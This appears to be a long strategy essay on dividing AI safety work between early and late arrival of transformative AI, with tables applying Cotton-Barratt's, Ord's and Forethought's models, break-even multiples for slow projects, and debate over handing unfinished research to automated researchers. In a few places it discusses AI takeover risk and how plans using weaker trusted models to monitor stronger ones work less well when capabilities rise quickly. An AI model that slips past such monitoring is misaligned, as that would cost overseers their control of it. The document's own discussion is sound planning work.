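| Input or result | 2015 median | December 2026 | Value that gives a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 4.2 | 0.86 |
| **Direct model, v(S)/v(L)** | 3.3 | 4.9 | |
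| h(L)/h(S) | 3 | 1/3 (a guess) | 1.3 |
| **Growth model, v(S)/v(L)** | 0.66 | 0.26 | |

In the direct model, people with different forecasts should reach the same answer. Ord's forecast gives only a 20% chance of arrival within five years, but his probability ratio is still at least 0.25, which is above the break-even point. Most of the advantage comes from the resource ratio. If both problems received the same total work, the result would fall to about 1.2.

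The growth model's result depends almost entirely on how past work was divided. In 2015 the median respondent thought that late arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival. That ratio has probably reversed. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the categories with the most staff are a miscellaneous group of mostly empirical research, the safety of large language models, and interpretability, and much of this work is closely tied to current systems. If early arrival has now received three times as much work as late arrival, the model gives a ratio of early to late value of 0.78 × 1/3, or 0.26, so an extra unit of work on late arrival is almost four times as valuable as one on early arrival. If the 2015 division still held, the ratio would be 2.3 and extra work on early arrival would be more valuable.

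Nobody appears to have measured how the safety community divides its effort between early and late arrival of advanced AI. Delaney suggests that someone should, and the result would be more useful for deciding how to divide research than a slightly better forecast of arrival dates.

The planner also has to decide which model fits the project. Testing an AI system before release may bring nobody new into the field, so the direct model describes it fairly well, and it does the most good if it targets early arrival. A training programme is meant to produce future researchers, so it fits the growth model better. Much research both contributes directly and draws people into the field. A paper in a neglected area can attract ten more people to it, while the hundredth paper in a popular area probably attracts nobody.

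### The case for higher leverage in early scenarios

The most common argument for concentrating on early arrival is neglectedness, which the resource ratio measures. Multiplier, drawing on Greenblatt, predicts that many more people, including world leaders, will pay attention to the problem if AI takes longer. Existing projects would also have more time to produce results. Delaney adds that the world isn't taking the prospect of very rapid near-term AI progress very seriously, so the few people who are have disproportionate influence.

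This argument gets weaker as more people act on it. If the field has already moved most of its staff to early scenarios, an extra researcher there joins many others, while work that is useful only if AGI arrives late becomes neglected. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues for working on worlds where AGI comes in twenty or fifty years, as well as those where it comes in the next ten. Neglect outside the field is still a reason to favour work on early arrival, though, because governments and universities would have little time to respond to it.

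Recent arguments about predictability update the nearsightedness term. Multiplier points out that if AI arrives soon, people probably already know which companies and countries will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office. Researchers can therefore target their work precisely. A researcher preparing for 2040 has to guess at all of these, and Delaney notes that the guesses are especially poor if the AI of that time doesn't descend from language models. Greenblatt also thinks that people reason better about concrete, nearby events than about distant ones.

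Multiplier quantifies these arguments. It starts from the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some will come before transformative AI and others after. Greenblatt endorsed rough shares for each period. The paper then multiplies the shares for years before 2029 by 3 and those for years after 2036 by 1/3, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
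|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The multipliers make the earliest period the most important, although it has the smallest share of the decisions. They come from a 2024 internal survey by a funder, CG, which asked a slightly different question. Multipliers of 2 and 1/2 would instead spread the weight much more evenly, with 32% for the first period and 21% for the last. The original multipliers have a ratio of 9 between the earliest and latest periods. This is similar to the leverage in Cotton-Barratt's direct model, where n and r together give 15 with the 2015 medians and about 6 in the rerun. The similarity is weak evidence because all of these numbers are guesses by people in the same small community.

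Early arrival may also be more dangerous. If AI research is automated soon, Forethought expects AI capabilities to rise faster afterward than if it is automated later. Many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and these plans work less well when the stronger models improve very quickly. On the other hand, today's systems gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, so they may be unusually easy to make safe. Forethought still thinks the overall risk is probably higher if AI comes early.

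### When higher risk makes effort more valuable

Greenblatt thinks effort usually does more good in riskier worlds, but says this depends on how high the risk is. One way to see why is to assume that the chance of success, P, follows a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. A small improvement in the situation then raises P in proportion to P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%.

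Suppose an optimist gives an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI arrives early and 95% if it arrives late. The slopes are 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the same improvement does over three times as much good in the early scenario. A pessimist might put these chances at 2% and 20%. The slopes are then about 0.02 and 0.16, so the improvement does about eight times as much good in the late scenario.

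Delaney lists one argument for working on early arrival and one for working on late arrival. The optimist's argument, which he calls "firefighting", is that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger is concentrated in unusually early arrival, so work should focus there. The pessimist's argument is that if early arrival is almost certainly fatal, work should focus on the later worlds where success is possible. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", after the card player who assumes that the one card that can save the hand is coming.

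Two people can therefore agree on every date and still choose opposite strategies because they disagree about how hard alignment is. *Success without dignity* takes a middle position, arguing that many outcomes are possible and that every improvement helps. On that view, higher risk is not a strong reason to abandon early scenarios.

The logistic curve also conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's model at low levels of effort. With logarithmic returns, the first units of effort are the most valuable, so a neglected scenario always looks attractive, but on a logistic curve those units may do almost nothing. Someone who thinks that arrival in 2028 is hopeless should therefore reject logarithmic returns for that scenario and stop counting its neglect as a reason to work on it.

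### Changing course and carrying work over

Work aimed at early arrival may also be easier to redirect. Delaney argues that people who prepared for early arrival will have time to make new plans if AI comes late, while people who prepared for late arrival and learn in 2028 that they were wrong will not. He makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

Greenblatt expects work focused on early arrival to remain useful in most areas, and to do little harm, if AI comes late. He thinks work focused on late arrival carries over less well if AI comes early. Cotton-Barratt's models leave out this carryover because they treat early and late arrival as independent problems, an assumption he himself called unrealistic.

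A planner can add this to the comparison with two more numbers. Let a be the fraction of the value of late-focused work that early-focused work still provides if AI arrives late. Let b be the corresponding fraction for late-focused work if AI arrives early. A unit of early-focused work is then worth v(S) + a × v(L), and a unit of late-focused work is worth v(L) + b × v(S). Early-focused work is better whenever

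v(S)/v(L) > (1 − a) / (1 − b).

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, which are invented numbers that fit Greenblatt's claim, early-focused work needs a ratio of only 0.63 instead of 1. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 growth model gave 0.66, so early-focused work would be slightly better even under that model. It would still be worse under the rerun, which gave 0.26.

There is little evidence about the values of a and b. Monitoring methods and experienced staff may well carry over, while a detailed safety plan for one company's 2027 model probably won't. Multiplier distinguishes two kinds of preparation for late arrival. A master's degree is fairly flexible and stays useful across many later dates, whereas researchers preparing for late arrival have to anticipate a situation that may never occur.

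Early-focused work could also do harm if AI arrives late, which would reduce *a* or even make it negative. Cotton-Barratt worried that a large effort might make people think its supporters were confident that AI was coming soon. If AI then didn't arrive soon, the field could look silly and struggle to get attention for the more likely late scenario. He thought people could guard against this. Someone who replied to Greenblatt warned that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify racing to the frontier. That is a good reason to be careful about what people do in the name of early arrival, but it has little bearing on a team that tests models or studies how to control them.

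### The case for higher leverage in late scenarios

The most direct argument for aiming effort at late scenarios is that people will have more resources by then. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which has funded and staffed much of AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between 2 and 6 from 2027 to 2035. Researchers would also have eight more years to find better ideas about what to do.

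Late scenarios become less attractive to a group as everyone else's effort grows, which is the neglectedness argument, but more attractive as its own resources grow. With logarithmic returns, the group's importance depends on its share of total resources. If its budget and the field's both grow by 21% a year, its share stays the same, and waiting neither helps nor hurts. Late arrival favours a group that expects to grow faster than the field.

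Individuals often expect their influence to grow. Delaney points out that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and gaining influence quickly. A graduate student who can do little to affect what happens in 2028 might run a government office by 2040. He therefore advises people already in AI companies and important government jobs to focus on very early arrival, and high-school students to focus on later dates, even if they all share the same forecast.

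Late arrival also leaves time for work with many steps that must be done in order. Delaney gives international agreements as a possible example. Forethought adds supporting candidates for state or junior national offices, who may later reach more powerful ones, and building an AI safety community in China, which is slow. China's attitude to safety also matters more if AI comes late, because Chinese companies are then more likely to lead. Delaney notes that someone who expects the Trump administration to ignore calls for AI regulation may find policy work more promising on longer timelines.

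On balance, Delaney finds the case for focusing on early arrival a bit stronger. He suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, though he calls this very simplistic. In the illustrative distribution, the 30th percentile falls in early 2031, about four years away and modestly earlier than the 2034 median. Someone who follows his advice would favour two- or three-year projects over both emergency measures and ten-year programmes, although he also thinks that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all dates.

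### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Most of these arguments are about how much people can reduce the risk of AI takeover. In a note published by Forethought in January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill asked how good the future will be if people succeed. They described what the world might look like if AI research became fully automated by each of three dates.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it. The world will look much as it does now, with little government spending on safety and no binding international agreements. Software improvements will probably drive a very fast rise in capabilities, which could let one company or government overpower all the others.

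If automation happens by the end of 2035, the United States will probably still lead, though China may have overtaken it, especially if China can make its own advanced chips. Today's leading companies may have lost their position to others or to a government project. Society will have had a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation will probably be slower than in the 2027 scenario.

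If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community will have had twenty years to learn and build up money, but it may have few good ways to spend it if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China. Capabilities will probably rise even more slowly than they would with an earlier arrival, leaving time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour.

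The note separates two kinds of benefit. *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the chance of AI takeover, multiplied by how valuable the future will be if no takeover occurs. *Trajectory impact* is how much better a future without a takeover becomes, for example from preventing a coup that uses AI, multiplied by the chance that no takeover occurs. The second factor is needed in each case because preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then controls the world, and preventing a dictatorship achieves nothing if AI has already taken over.

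To estimate how valuable the future would be without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one. They then guessed the chance of overcoming each of four obstacles, given that the earlier ones had been overcome.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
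| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| **Product reported in the note** | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Dividing the 2035 product by the 2027 product gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill, so preventing a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more if AI research becomes automated in 2035 than if it does in 2027. MacAskill is far more pessimistic about the future, mostly because he doubts that enough people with power will have good values, but this hardly affects a comparison between dates. The future also looks better if automation comes in 2035 than in 2045, by a factor of 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Taylor's factor may be too high, because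 her four percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would reduce it to about 1.75.

The middle date, 2035, does best because the risk of a coup in the United States falls with later arrival, while the risk of Chinese dominance rises. Taylor puts the chance that a coup gives a few people control of a dominant United States at 22% in the 2027 scenario, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over everyone else at 10%, 30% and 50% in the same three scenarios, and thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. Readers who see less difference between American and Chinese dominance would have much less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045.

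By these ratios, a direct worker who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this threshold, and advises them to focus on early arrival. It is less convinced that funders do, partly because money might later pay for large numbers of AI researchers, and it advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

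By contrast, Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the long-run trajectory focus on later dates, such as 2045. A takeover is less likely if AI comes late, so their improvements are more likely to matter. It is unclear whether they could also achieve larger improvements. They would understand the problems better and have more resources, but today's safety community has unusually close ties to the leading AI companies and would probably lose influence if governments or Chinese companies took over development.

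Greenblatt finds this the most appealing argument against his position. It would change his advice if a large share of all work should aim at improving the future beyond preventing takeover, and if that work had more leverage if AI arrived late. He doubts both claims, but is very uncertain.

The scenarios have also shifted since Taylor and MacAskill wrote. Someone preparing for automation by the end of 2027 had almost two years in January 2026 but has only about one in December, so only work that is nearly ready can still help. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, early automation has also become more likely.

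Forethought describes the note as rough and says several of its probabilities are guesses. Taylor and MacAskill initially expected the future to be better if AI came later, but changed their minds while making the estimates, largely because of China. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They care more about the term being missing than about its size, and adding it to Cotton-Barratt's formula supports that view. Dividing the direct model's 4.9 by 1.29 or 1.54 gives 3.8 or 3.2, which still favours early work, but switching to the growth model changes the answer to 0.26.

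## Valuing a project that needs five years or more

A ten-year project can produce everything its researchers hoped for and still come too late. To allow for this, a planner multiplies what the finished work would be worth by the chance that transformative AI has not arrived before the work takes effect. If the horizon is h years,

expected value = V × S(h) + v₁ × S(t₁) + v₂ × S(t₂) + …

V is the payoff if the project finishes in time, after allowing for the ordinary chance that the research doesn't work. The other terms are for partial results, where v is the value of a result that comes out t years from now. A project that is useless until it is complete has only the first term.

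The horizon has to include the time other people need to act on the result. If researchers take six years to develop a theory and the theory takes another two to reach the engineers who need it, the horizon is eight years.

### Ord's five-year book

Ord uses his forecast to value a book that takes five years to have an effect. The book has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

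When Toby Ord started *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he wasn't sure he should write it, because he thought artificial general intelligence might arrive before the book could help. There was enough time, and he often meets people working on these risks who say the book inspired them. After it came out, he believed it was too late to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

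One success doesn't show that the next book will arrive in time, but the arithmetic is sound for anyone who shares his forecast. Under the illustrative distribution for December 2026, a book that takes five years keeps 65% of its value.

People often overestimate the loss by treating their median date as a deadline. The median of the illustrative distribution is about 2034, so a ten-year project that starts now will finish two or three years after it. Someone who treats 2034 as a deadline would value the project at nothing, but it keeps 40% of its value.

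### Break-even multiples

A project that keeps 40% of its value may still not be worth doing, because the same people and money could go to a quicker one. The *break-even multiple* is how many times more valuable the slow project must be, if it finishes in time, to match the quick one. For a project that takes h years, compared with one that takes two, the multiple is S(2)/S(h). This assumes both projects use the same total labour, such as ten people for two years or two people for ten.

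The table gives the multiples for three forecasts. The shortest is Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI research, using the dates in Multiplier: a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Both figures fit a steady 15% chance of arrival each year from December 2026, so the multiple is 1/0.85 raised to the number of extra years the slow project takes.

| Horizon of the slow project | Illustrative distribution | Ord's forecast (interpolated) | Shorter distribution |
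|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.85/0.65 = 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 0.85/0.40 = 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 20 years | 0.85/0.20 = 4.3 | 2.2 | 19 |

The three forecasts give nearly the same result for five-year projects. A planner who isn't sure that a five-year project is at least 1.6 times as good as the quick alternative should spend more time comparing the projects and less on refining the forecast. At twenty years, the forecast matters a great deal. The figure of 19 is probably too high, because it comes from extending the 15% rate far beyond the dates Greenblatt gave, and most forecasters expect a long tail.

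A high chance of very early arrival hurts slow projects less than it seems to. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, the two-year project is too late as well, so only the chance of arrival between the two finishing dates affects the multiple. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of arrival within two years but a 30% chance that it takes more than ten. Their ten-year multiple is 0.50/0.30, or about 1.7, lower than in the illustrative distribution. This person has good reason to prefer a three-month test to either project, but less reason than most people to prefer the two-year project to the ten-year one.

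The multiple also depends on what the team would do instead of the ten-year project. A team that turns it down will usually do several quick projects one after another, and the later ones may also come too late. With the illustrative distribution, five consecutive two-year projects have chances of about 85%, 71%, 59%, 49% and 40% of finishing in time, which average 61%. To match that series, the ten-year project needs to be only about 1.5 times as valuable per year of work (0.61/0.40). This assumes the team keeps finding quick projects as good as the first.

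These figures do not include leverage. Ord thinks the neglectedness of direct work today sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If quick work does twice as much good because it is neglected, the ten-year multiple rises from 2.1 to 4.3.

### How often the slow option stays best

Taking both effects into account, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

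To check whether this guess is plausible, suppose the values of someone's options are spread so widely that the best beats the second best by more than a factor of r with probability 1/r. If the second-best option takes two years, a best option that takes five years stays ahead 76% of the time in the illustrative distribution, and one that takes ten years stays ahead 47% of the time. Doubling the value of quick work halves those figures to 38% and 24%. Ord's guess falls within this range, though towards the optimistic end if neglect matters a lot.

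The ten-year option does less well if the options are closer together. With a chance of 1/r² instead of 1/r, it stays ahead only 22% of the time, even before any allowance for neglect. A theorist with one unusual talent probably has widely spread options, but a good generalist who could do any of five jobs about equally well should usually take a quick one.

### Partial results, overruns and yearly benefits

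Early results can lower the multiple a good deal. Suppose a ten-year project delivers 10% of its value after two years, another 30% after five and the rest at the end. It then keeps 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.40, or 52%, of its value, and the multiple falls from 2.1 to 1.6. Even if producing the early results delays the rest by two years, the multiple is only about 1.7.

A project that needs five years or more has value before it is finished only if people can use its early results. For example, scaling laws are useful without a complete theory of deep learning, but half a book is worth very little. Vladimir_Nesov argues that an unfinished theory may also keep some of its value if AI systems can complete it.

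Overruns have the opposite effect. *Overruns and Errors in Estimating Development Cost, Time, and Outcome* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) notes that economists were interested in late and over-budget military projects well before they became front-page news. If every project takes 50% longer than planned, the two-year project takes three years and the ten-year project takes fifteen. The ten-year multiple rises from 2.1 to 2.7, because the same percentage delay adds five years to the slow project and only one to the quick one. The five-year multiple rises from 1.3 to 1.5.

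A planner should therefore use a range of finishing dates. If a project scheduled for ten years has a 50% chance of taking ten years, a 30% chance of taking fifteen and a 20% chance of taking twenty, its chance of finishing in time is about 33% and the multiple is 2.6. Using the official schedule would overstate the project's value by about a quarter.

Some slow investments, such as the two-year master's degree in Multiplier's example, bring benefits each year instead of all at once. The degree makes each year of work 40% more valuable until the end of 2036. To choose between taking the degree and going straight to work, the student can add up the years they expect to work by then, before transformative AI arrives. In the illustrative distribution, going straight to work gives about 6.7 expected years. Taking the degree first leaves 4.9 expected years, each worth 1.4 years of work without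 the degree, for a total of 6.8. In the shorter distribution, the totals are 4.9 for going straight to work and 4.5 for taking the degree. The totals are close in both distributions, so how much the student would enjoy the degree could reasonably decide the matter.

### The argument for doing slow work later

A simple argument supports postponing all slow work. If transformative AI arrives late, people can do the slow work later and lose little by waiting. If it arrives early, only quick work done now will help. So everyone should do quick work now and move to slow work later if there is time.

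This is good advice for a single short delay. Suppose a team must choose whether to do a two-year project or a ten-year project first. Doing the slow project second moves its finish from year ten to year twelve and lowers its chance of being in time from 40% to about 35%. Doing the quick project second lowers its chance from 85% to 35%, and it may lose all its value if it concerns models nobody will be using by then. The slow project would have to be worth almost ten times as much as the quick one to go first.

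But the same reasoning will seem just as good in two years, when the team will probably have another urgent quick project. If the team makes the same choice each time, it will never start the ten-year project. A two-year delay reduces that project's expected value by about 13%, and a ten-year delay halves it.

The argument also relies on people learning that they have time for a long project early enough to start one. In the illustrative distribution, a ten-year project starting today has a 40% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, a ten-year project starting then will have about a 44% chance. The planner would therefore learn very little about whether to start from five years without transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, a ten-year project has to begin by 2030, when many forecasters may still expect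 arrival within three years.

Forethought gives the example of outreach to high-school and college students, which is much more valuable if AI research becomes automated in 2035 or 2045 than if it does in 2027. Waiting until 2033 to be confident that the early dates were wrong leaves students little of the time they need to become useful by 2035. A funder can pay one team to do quick work and another to do slow work, but the slow work still has to start before there is good evidence about which dates are right.

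### What gains from waiting and what loses

In his 2014 essay, Ord asked how the value of an hour's work on existential risk depends on when someone does it. He found one general reason to wait (nearsightedness) and four to start early.

Ord imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the most important risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to predict this, but she could have relied less on luck by waiting. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

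The median forecasts he cited put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, so waiting carried little risk. If the tenfold loss builds up evenly over thirty years, waiting five years makes a piece of research about 1.47 times as valuable. But in the illustrative distribution, putting off a five-year project by five years cuts its chance of finishing in time from 65% to 40%, or to about 0.62 of what it was. Together, these effects leave the project worth about 0.9 times as much as if it had started immediately (1.47 × 0.62). That difference is too small to rely on, but the lower chance of finishing in time removes most of the case for postponing specific research just to see the problem more clearly.

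*Course setting* means finding out whether the whole effort is going in the right direction and changing the direction if it isn't. It does more good the earlier it happens, because people spend fewer years on the wrong thing. Ord's example was a community that trains specialists for one risk when it should be training people who could work on several. Deciding how to divide effort between short and long horizons is itself course setting, so it should happen early.

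*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as education, political influence or a lower risk that the organisation collapses. Making these gains early leaves more years to use them. Ord counted only improvements that need little upkeep. By that standard, learning statistics counts but learning the details of this year's models probably doesn't.

*Growth* is work that produces more labour later. In 2014, Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours later. If technical safety staff keep increasing by 21% a year, an hour of labour becomes 2.6 hours after five years and 6.7 after ten, and takes about 24 years to reach a hundred. A very good recruiter could do much better than average, but movement building with a deadline in the 2030s still deserves a far smaller multiplier than Ord's. He also warned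 that very fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

Ord preferred to build up money, influence and committed people first, since all three can be used later for whatever turns out to matter. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, gives the subject academic credibility or helps with fundraising. In a postscript, he accepted Cotton-Barratt's case for some early direct work.

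### How much serial depth matters

The remaining reason to start early is serial depth, meaning that some work has to be done in sequence, which Ord compared to building a skyscraper one storey at a time. This is the main reply to the deferral argument, because adding people to such work later can't make up for the time lost by starting late.

Suppose a testing project and a theory each need 48 researcher-years. The tests are independent, so four people could finish them in twelve years, or twelve people in four. The theory has four stages of three years, each building on the one before, and only four people can usefully work on a stage. If a funder postpones both projects for five years and then has twelve people available for each, the testing project finishes in year nine, sooner than if four people had started today. The theory finishes in year seventeen instead of year twelve, and its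 chance of finishing in time drops from about 35% to 25%.

More money can speed up a project when there are many separate approaches to try. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied projects with many possible approaches, each unlikely to work. He showed that, under a variety of assumptions, a planner can shorten the expected time, but the expected cost rises faster and faster. In a simple version, each approach takes a year and has a 10% chance of success. Trying one at a time takes ten years and ten attempts on average. Trying five at a time takes 2.4 years and about twelve attempts, and trying twenty at a time takes 1.1 years and about 23 attempts. No budget can bring the time below one year, because each attempt takes that long. If each attempt at a theory of agents takes ten years, then funding a hundred theorists makes it more likely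 that one succeeds, but success is still at least ten years away.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a more general reason why extra researchers don't always help. Two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same thing add little to what one team would have found. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Parts of a training run must also wait for earlier parts, so more computing power allows more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

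It is unclear how large the effect is for safety research. Ord had doubts about it himself and knew only of business examples lasting a couple of years at most. If that is typical, a field could postpone most theory until transformative AI looked fairly close. Trammell, who focuses mainly on AI systems doing AI research, says that hardly anyone has studied how restrictive these limits are. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and observing at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

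Business projects may be a poor guide to theoretical research, though. A company usually knows what it wants to build, while researchers in agent foundations are still looking for the right concepts. They may have to work with one concept for years before they discover what is wrong with it and can develop a better one. This is a plausible reason to expect more than two years of serial depth, but it isn't enough to estimate the depth reliably, and people who propose slow projects have an incentive to overestimate it.

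### A checklist for work that might wait

These questions can help a planner decide whether a particular project needs to start now.

1. What is the shortest time the project could take with unlimited money and staff? The planner should list the stages that depend on one another and add up the minimum time for each. If the total is under two years, the project can probably wait.
2. If ten times as many people joined, would they finish sooner or just try more approaches? A project that would finish sooner is a good candidate for a later start with a larger team.
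3. Does the project depend on something that takes years whatever the budget, such as training students, gaining trust or winning elections? If so, it should start early.
4. Will better tools or newer models make the work much cheaper? A project that consists mostly of writing code gains from waiting if AI systems keep improving at programming. If they halve the labour it needs each year, a twelve-month job becomes a three-month job after two years.
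5. Would the result still be useful if the leading companies or the design of AI systems changed? If not, an early start only makes sense when the result can also be useful early.
6. What would the planner have to observe before starting later, and would there still be enough time after that? If nobody can name such an observation, postponing the project probably means abandoning it.
7. Can a small team do the first stage now? One or two people can often find out whether the later stages really depend on it, at a small fraction of the full cost. Because serial depth is so uncertain, this is often better than either funding the whole project or postponing all of it.

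## Whether AI systems could finish long-horizon research

If transformative AI arrives in the fourth year of a slow project, the work already done may still be useful if AI systems can complete the research. Passing an unfinished line of research to AI systems that continue it is called a *hand-off*. If hand-offs work, even someone who expects transformative AI within five years has a reason to start a ten-year programme.

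### Nesov's argument for starting anyway

Vladimir_Nesov made this case on LessWrong in April 2025. His argument has five steps.

1. At some point AI systems will do much of the research on alignment, either with human help or alone.
2. Someone has to decide what these automated researchers work on, and people can only direct them towards lines of research that they can already describe.
3. Human research today adds to those lines and makes them clearer, even when it comes nowhere near a usable result.
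4. If nobody has developed a line of research by then, people must rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study.
5. Partial progress therefore has value when automated researchers arrive, and how much depends on how well people understand the research by then.

None of these steps requires that transformative AI is likely to arrive late. Someone certain that it would come in 2029 could accept all five and still fund agent foundations in 2027. Nesov thinks the argument matters most for that kind of research.

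The argument holds only if there is some time between when AI systems can do useful research and when the results come too late. One commenter, Davidmanheim, thinks there could be plenty, since superintelligence may take a long time even if an early form of general AI comes soon. Another, Haiku, thinks safety research will almost certainly lose the race because research on making AI more capable is already far ahead. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, safety research stays behind.

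### Who would direct the automated researchers

In a reply to Vladimir_Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that a hand-off only happens if somebody assigns AI systems to the research. He expects the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they defer to, to make that decision. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, it will probably get no automated researchers, and the human work on it will have achieved nothing. He therefore wants researchers on slow projects to care a lot about credibility. Good relations with the companies would also help them get hired if the companies for a time need human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents.

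The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this gives company leaders too much importance. He argues that no company stays far ahead for long, and that outsiders can run their own research as long as one company sells its best model. He thinks researchers should learn to use AI systems well instead of trying to persuade executives. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies control the computing power and will keep more of it for themselves once automated research takes off. Wentworth replied that at least five companies have plenty, and he doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all.

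Thane Ruthenis warned that companies might stop selling models that are good enough to be dangerous, or sell them only to large customers they have vetted. If progress speeds up, he said, a public model ninety days behind the best one could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

Evidence from 2026 supports Wentworth on computing power and Ruthenis on access. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents $3,000 worth of model use for each of two research projects, and both agents left more than half of it unspent. But the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the average result in the manuscripts, which OpenAI released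 in October, took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. OpenAI had not released the model that produced them and gave no date for doing so, so an outside theorist could have afforded the computing but could not have used the model.

People planning a hand-off should therefore either arrange access with a company in advance or choose research that the second-best models can continue.

### How much value an unfinished project keeps

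Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post, agrees that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but thinks the early arrival of advanced AI would still make such work about ten times less useful. Working on theory also takes time away from testing current systems and from policy. The theory may be wrong, in which case giving it to automated researchers could entrench bad ideas. He adds that theorists have a motive to believe the argument, since it justifies what they already do.

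His tenfold reduction leaves more room for Nesov's argument than it seems to. Let H be the share of a project's full value that survives if transformative AI arrives before the project is finished. The expected value is then

V × [S(h) + (1 − S(h)) × H].

Under the illustrative distribution, a ten-year project keeps 40% of its value if H is zero. If H is 0.1, as Charbel-Raphaël's guess implies, it keeps 46%, and the break-even multiple against a two-year project falls from 2.1 to 1.8. If H is 0.3, it keeps 58%. For most planners, then, the possibility of hand-off adds modestly to the value the project already has from the chance that AI arrives late. For someone who is sure that AI will arrive within ten years, the project keeps only the fraction H of its value. An H of 0.1 would then mean a tenfold reduction, which would usually be enough to reject the project.

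The formula is too simple because it treats arrival in year one the same as arrival in year nine. A project has much less to hand over after one year of work than after nine. The formula also gives the two-year project no hand-off value, which slightly favors the slower project.

### The argument for leaving the work to AI

If AI systems will soon do this research quickly and cheaply, human work on it now may instead be worth less. Jurkovic would therefore postpone engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. Some mathematics is already cheap. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing model.

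A human head start may save automated researchers little time. If a theory takes ten years to develop at human speed and automated researchers work twenty times faster, they could develop it from nothing in six months. Four years of human work beforehand would save them about ten weeks, or about two weeks if they worked a hundred times faster. Few funders would pay for four years of research to save two weeks, though two weeks might matter in a crisis.

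Human work is worth much more if it changes what the automated researchers study. If they would never have chosen the right question on their own, the theory would not exist without the earlier human research. Nesov's argument is about choosing what to study, so it is strongest for questions that AI systems would probably overlook or misunderstand. It gives little reason to spend human years proving lemmas about a question that everyone already agrees on.

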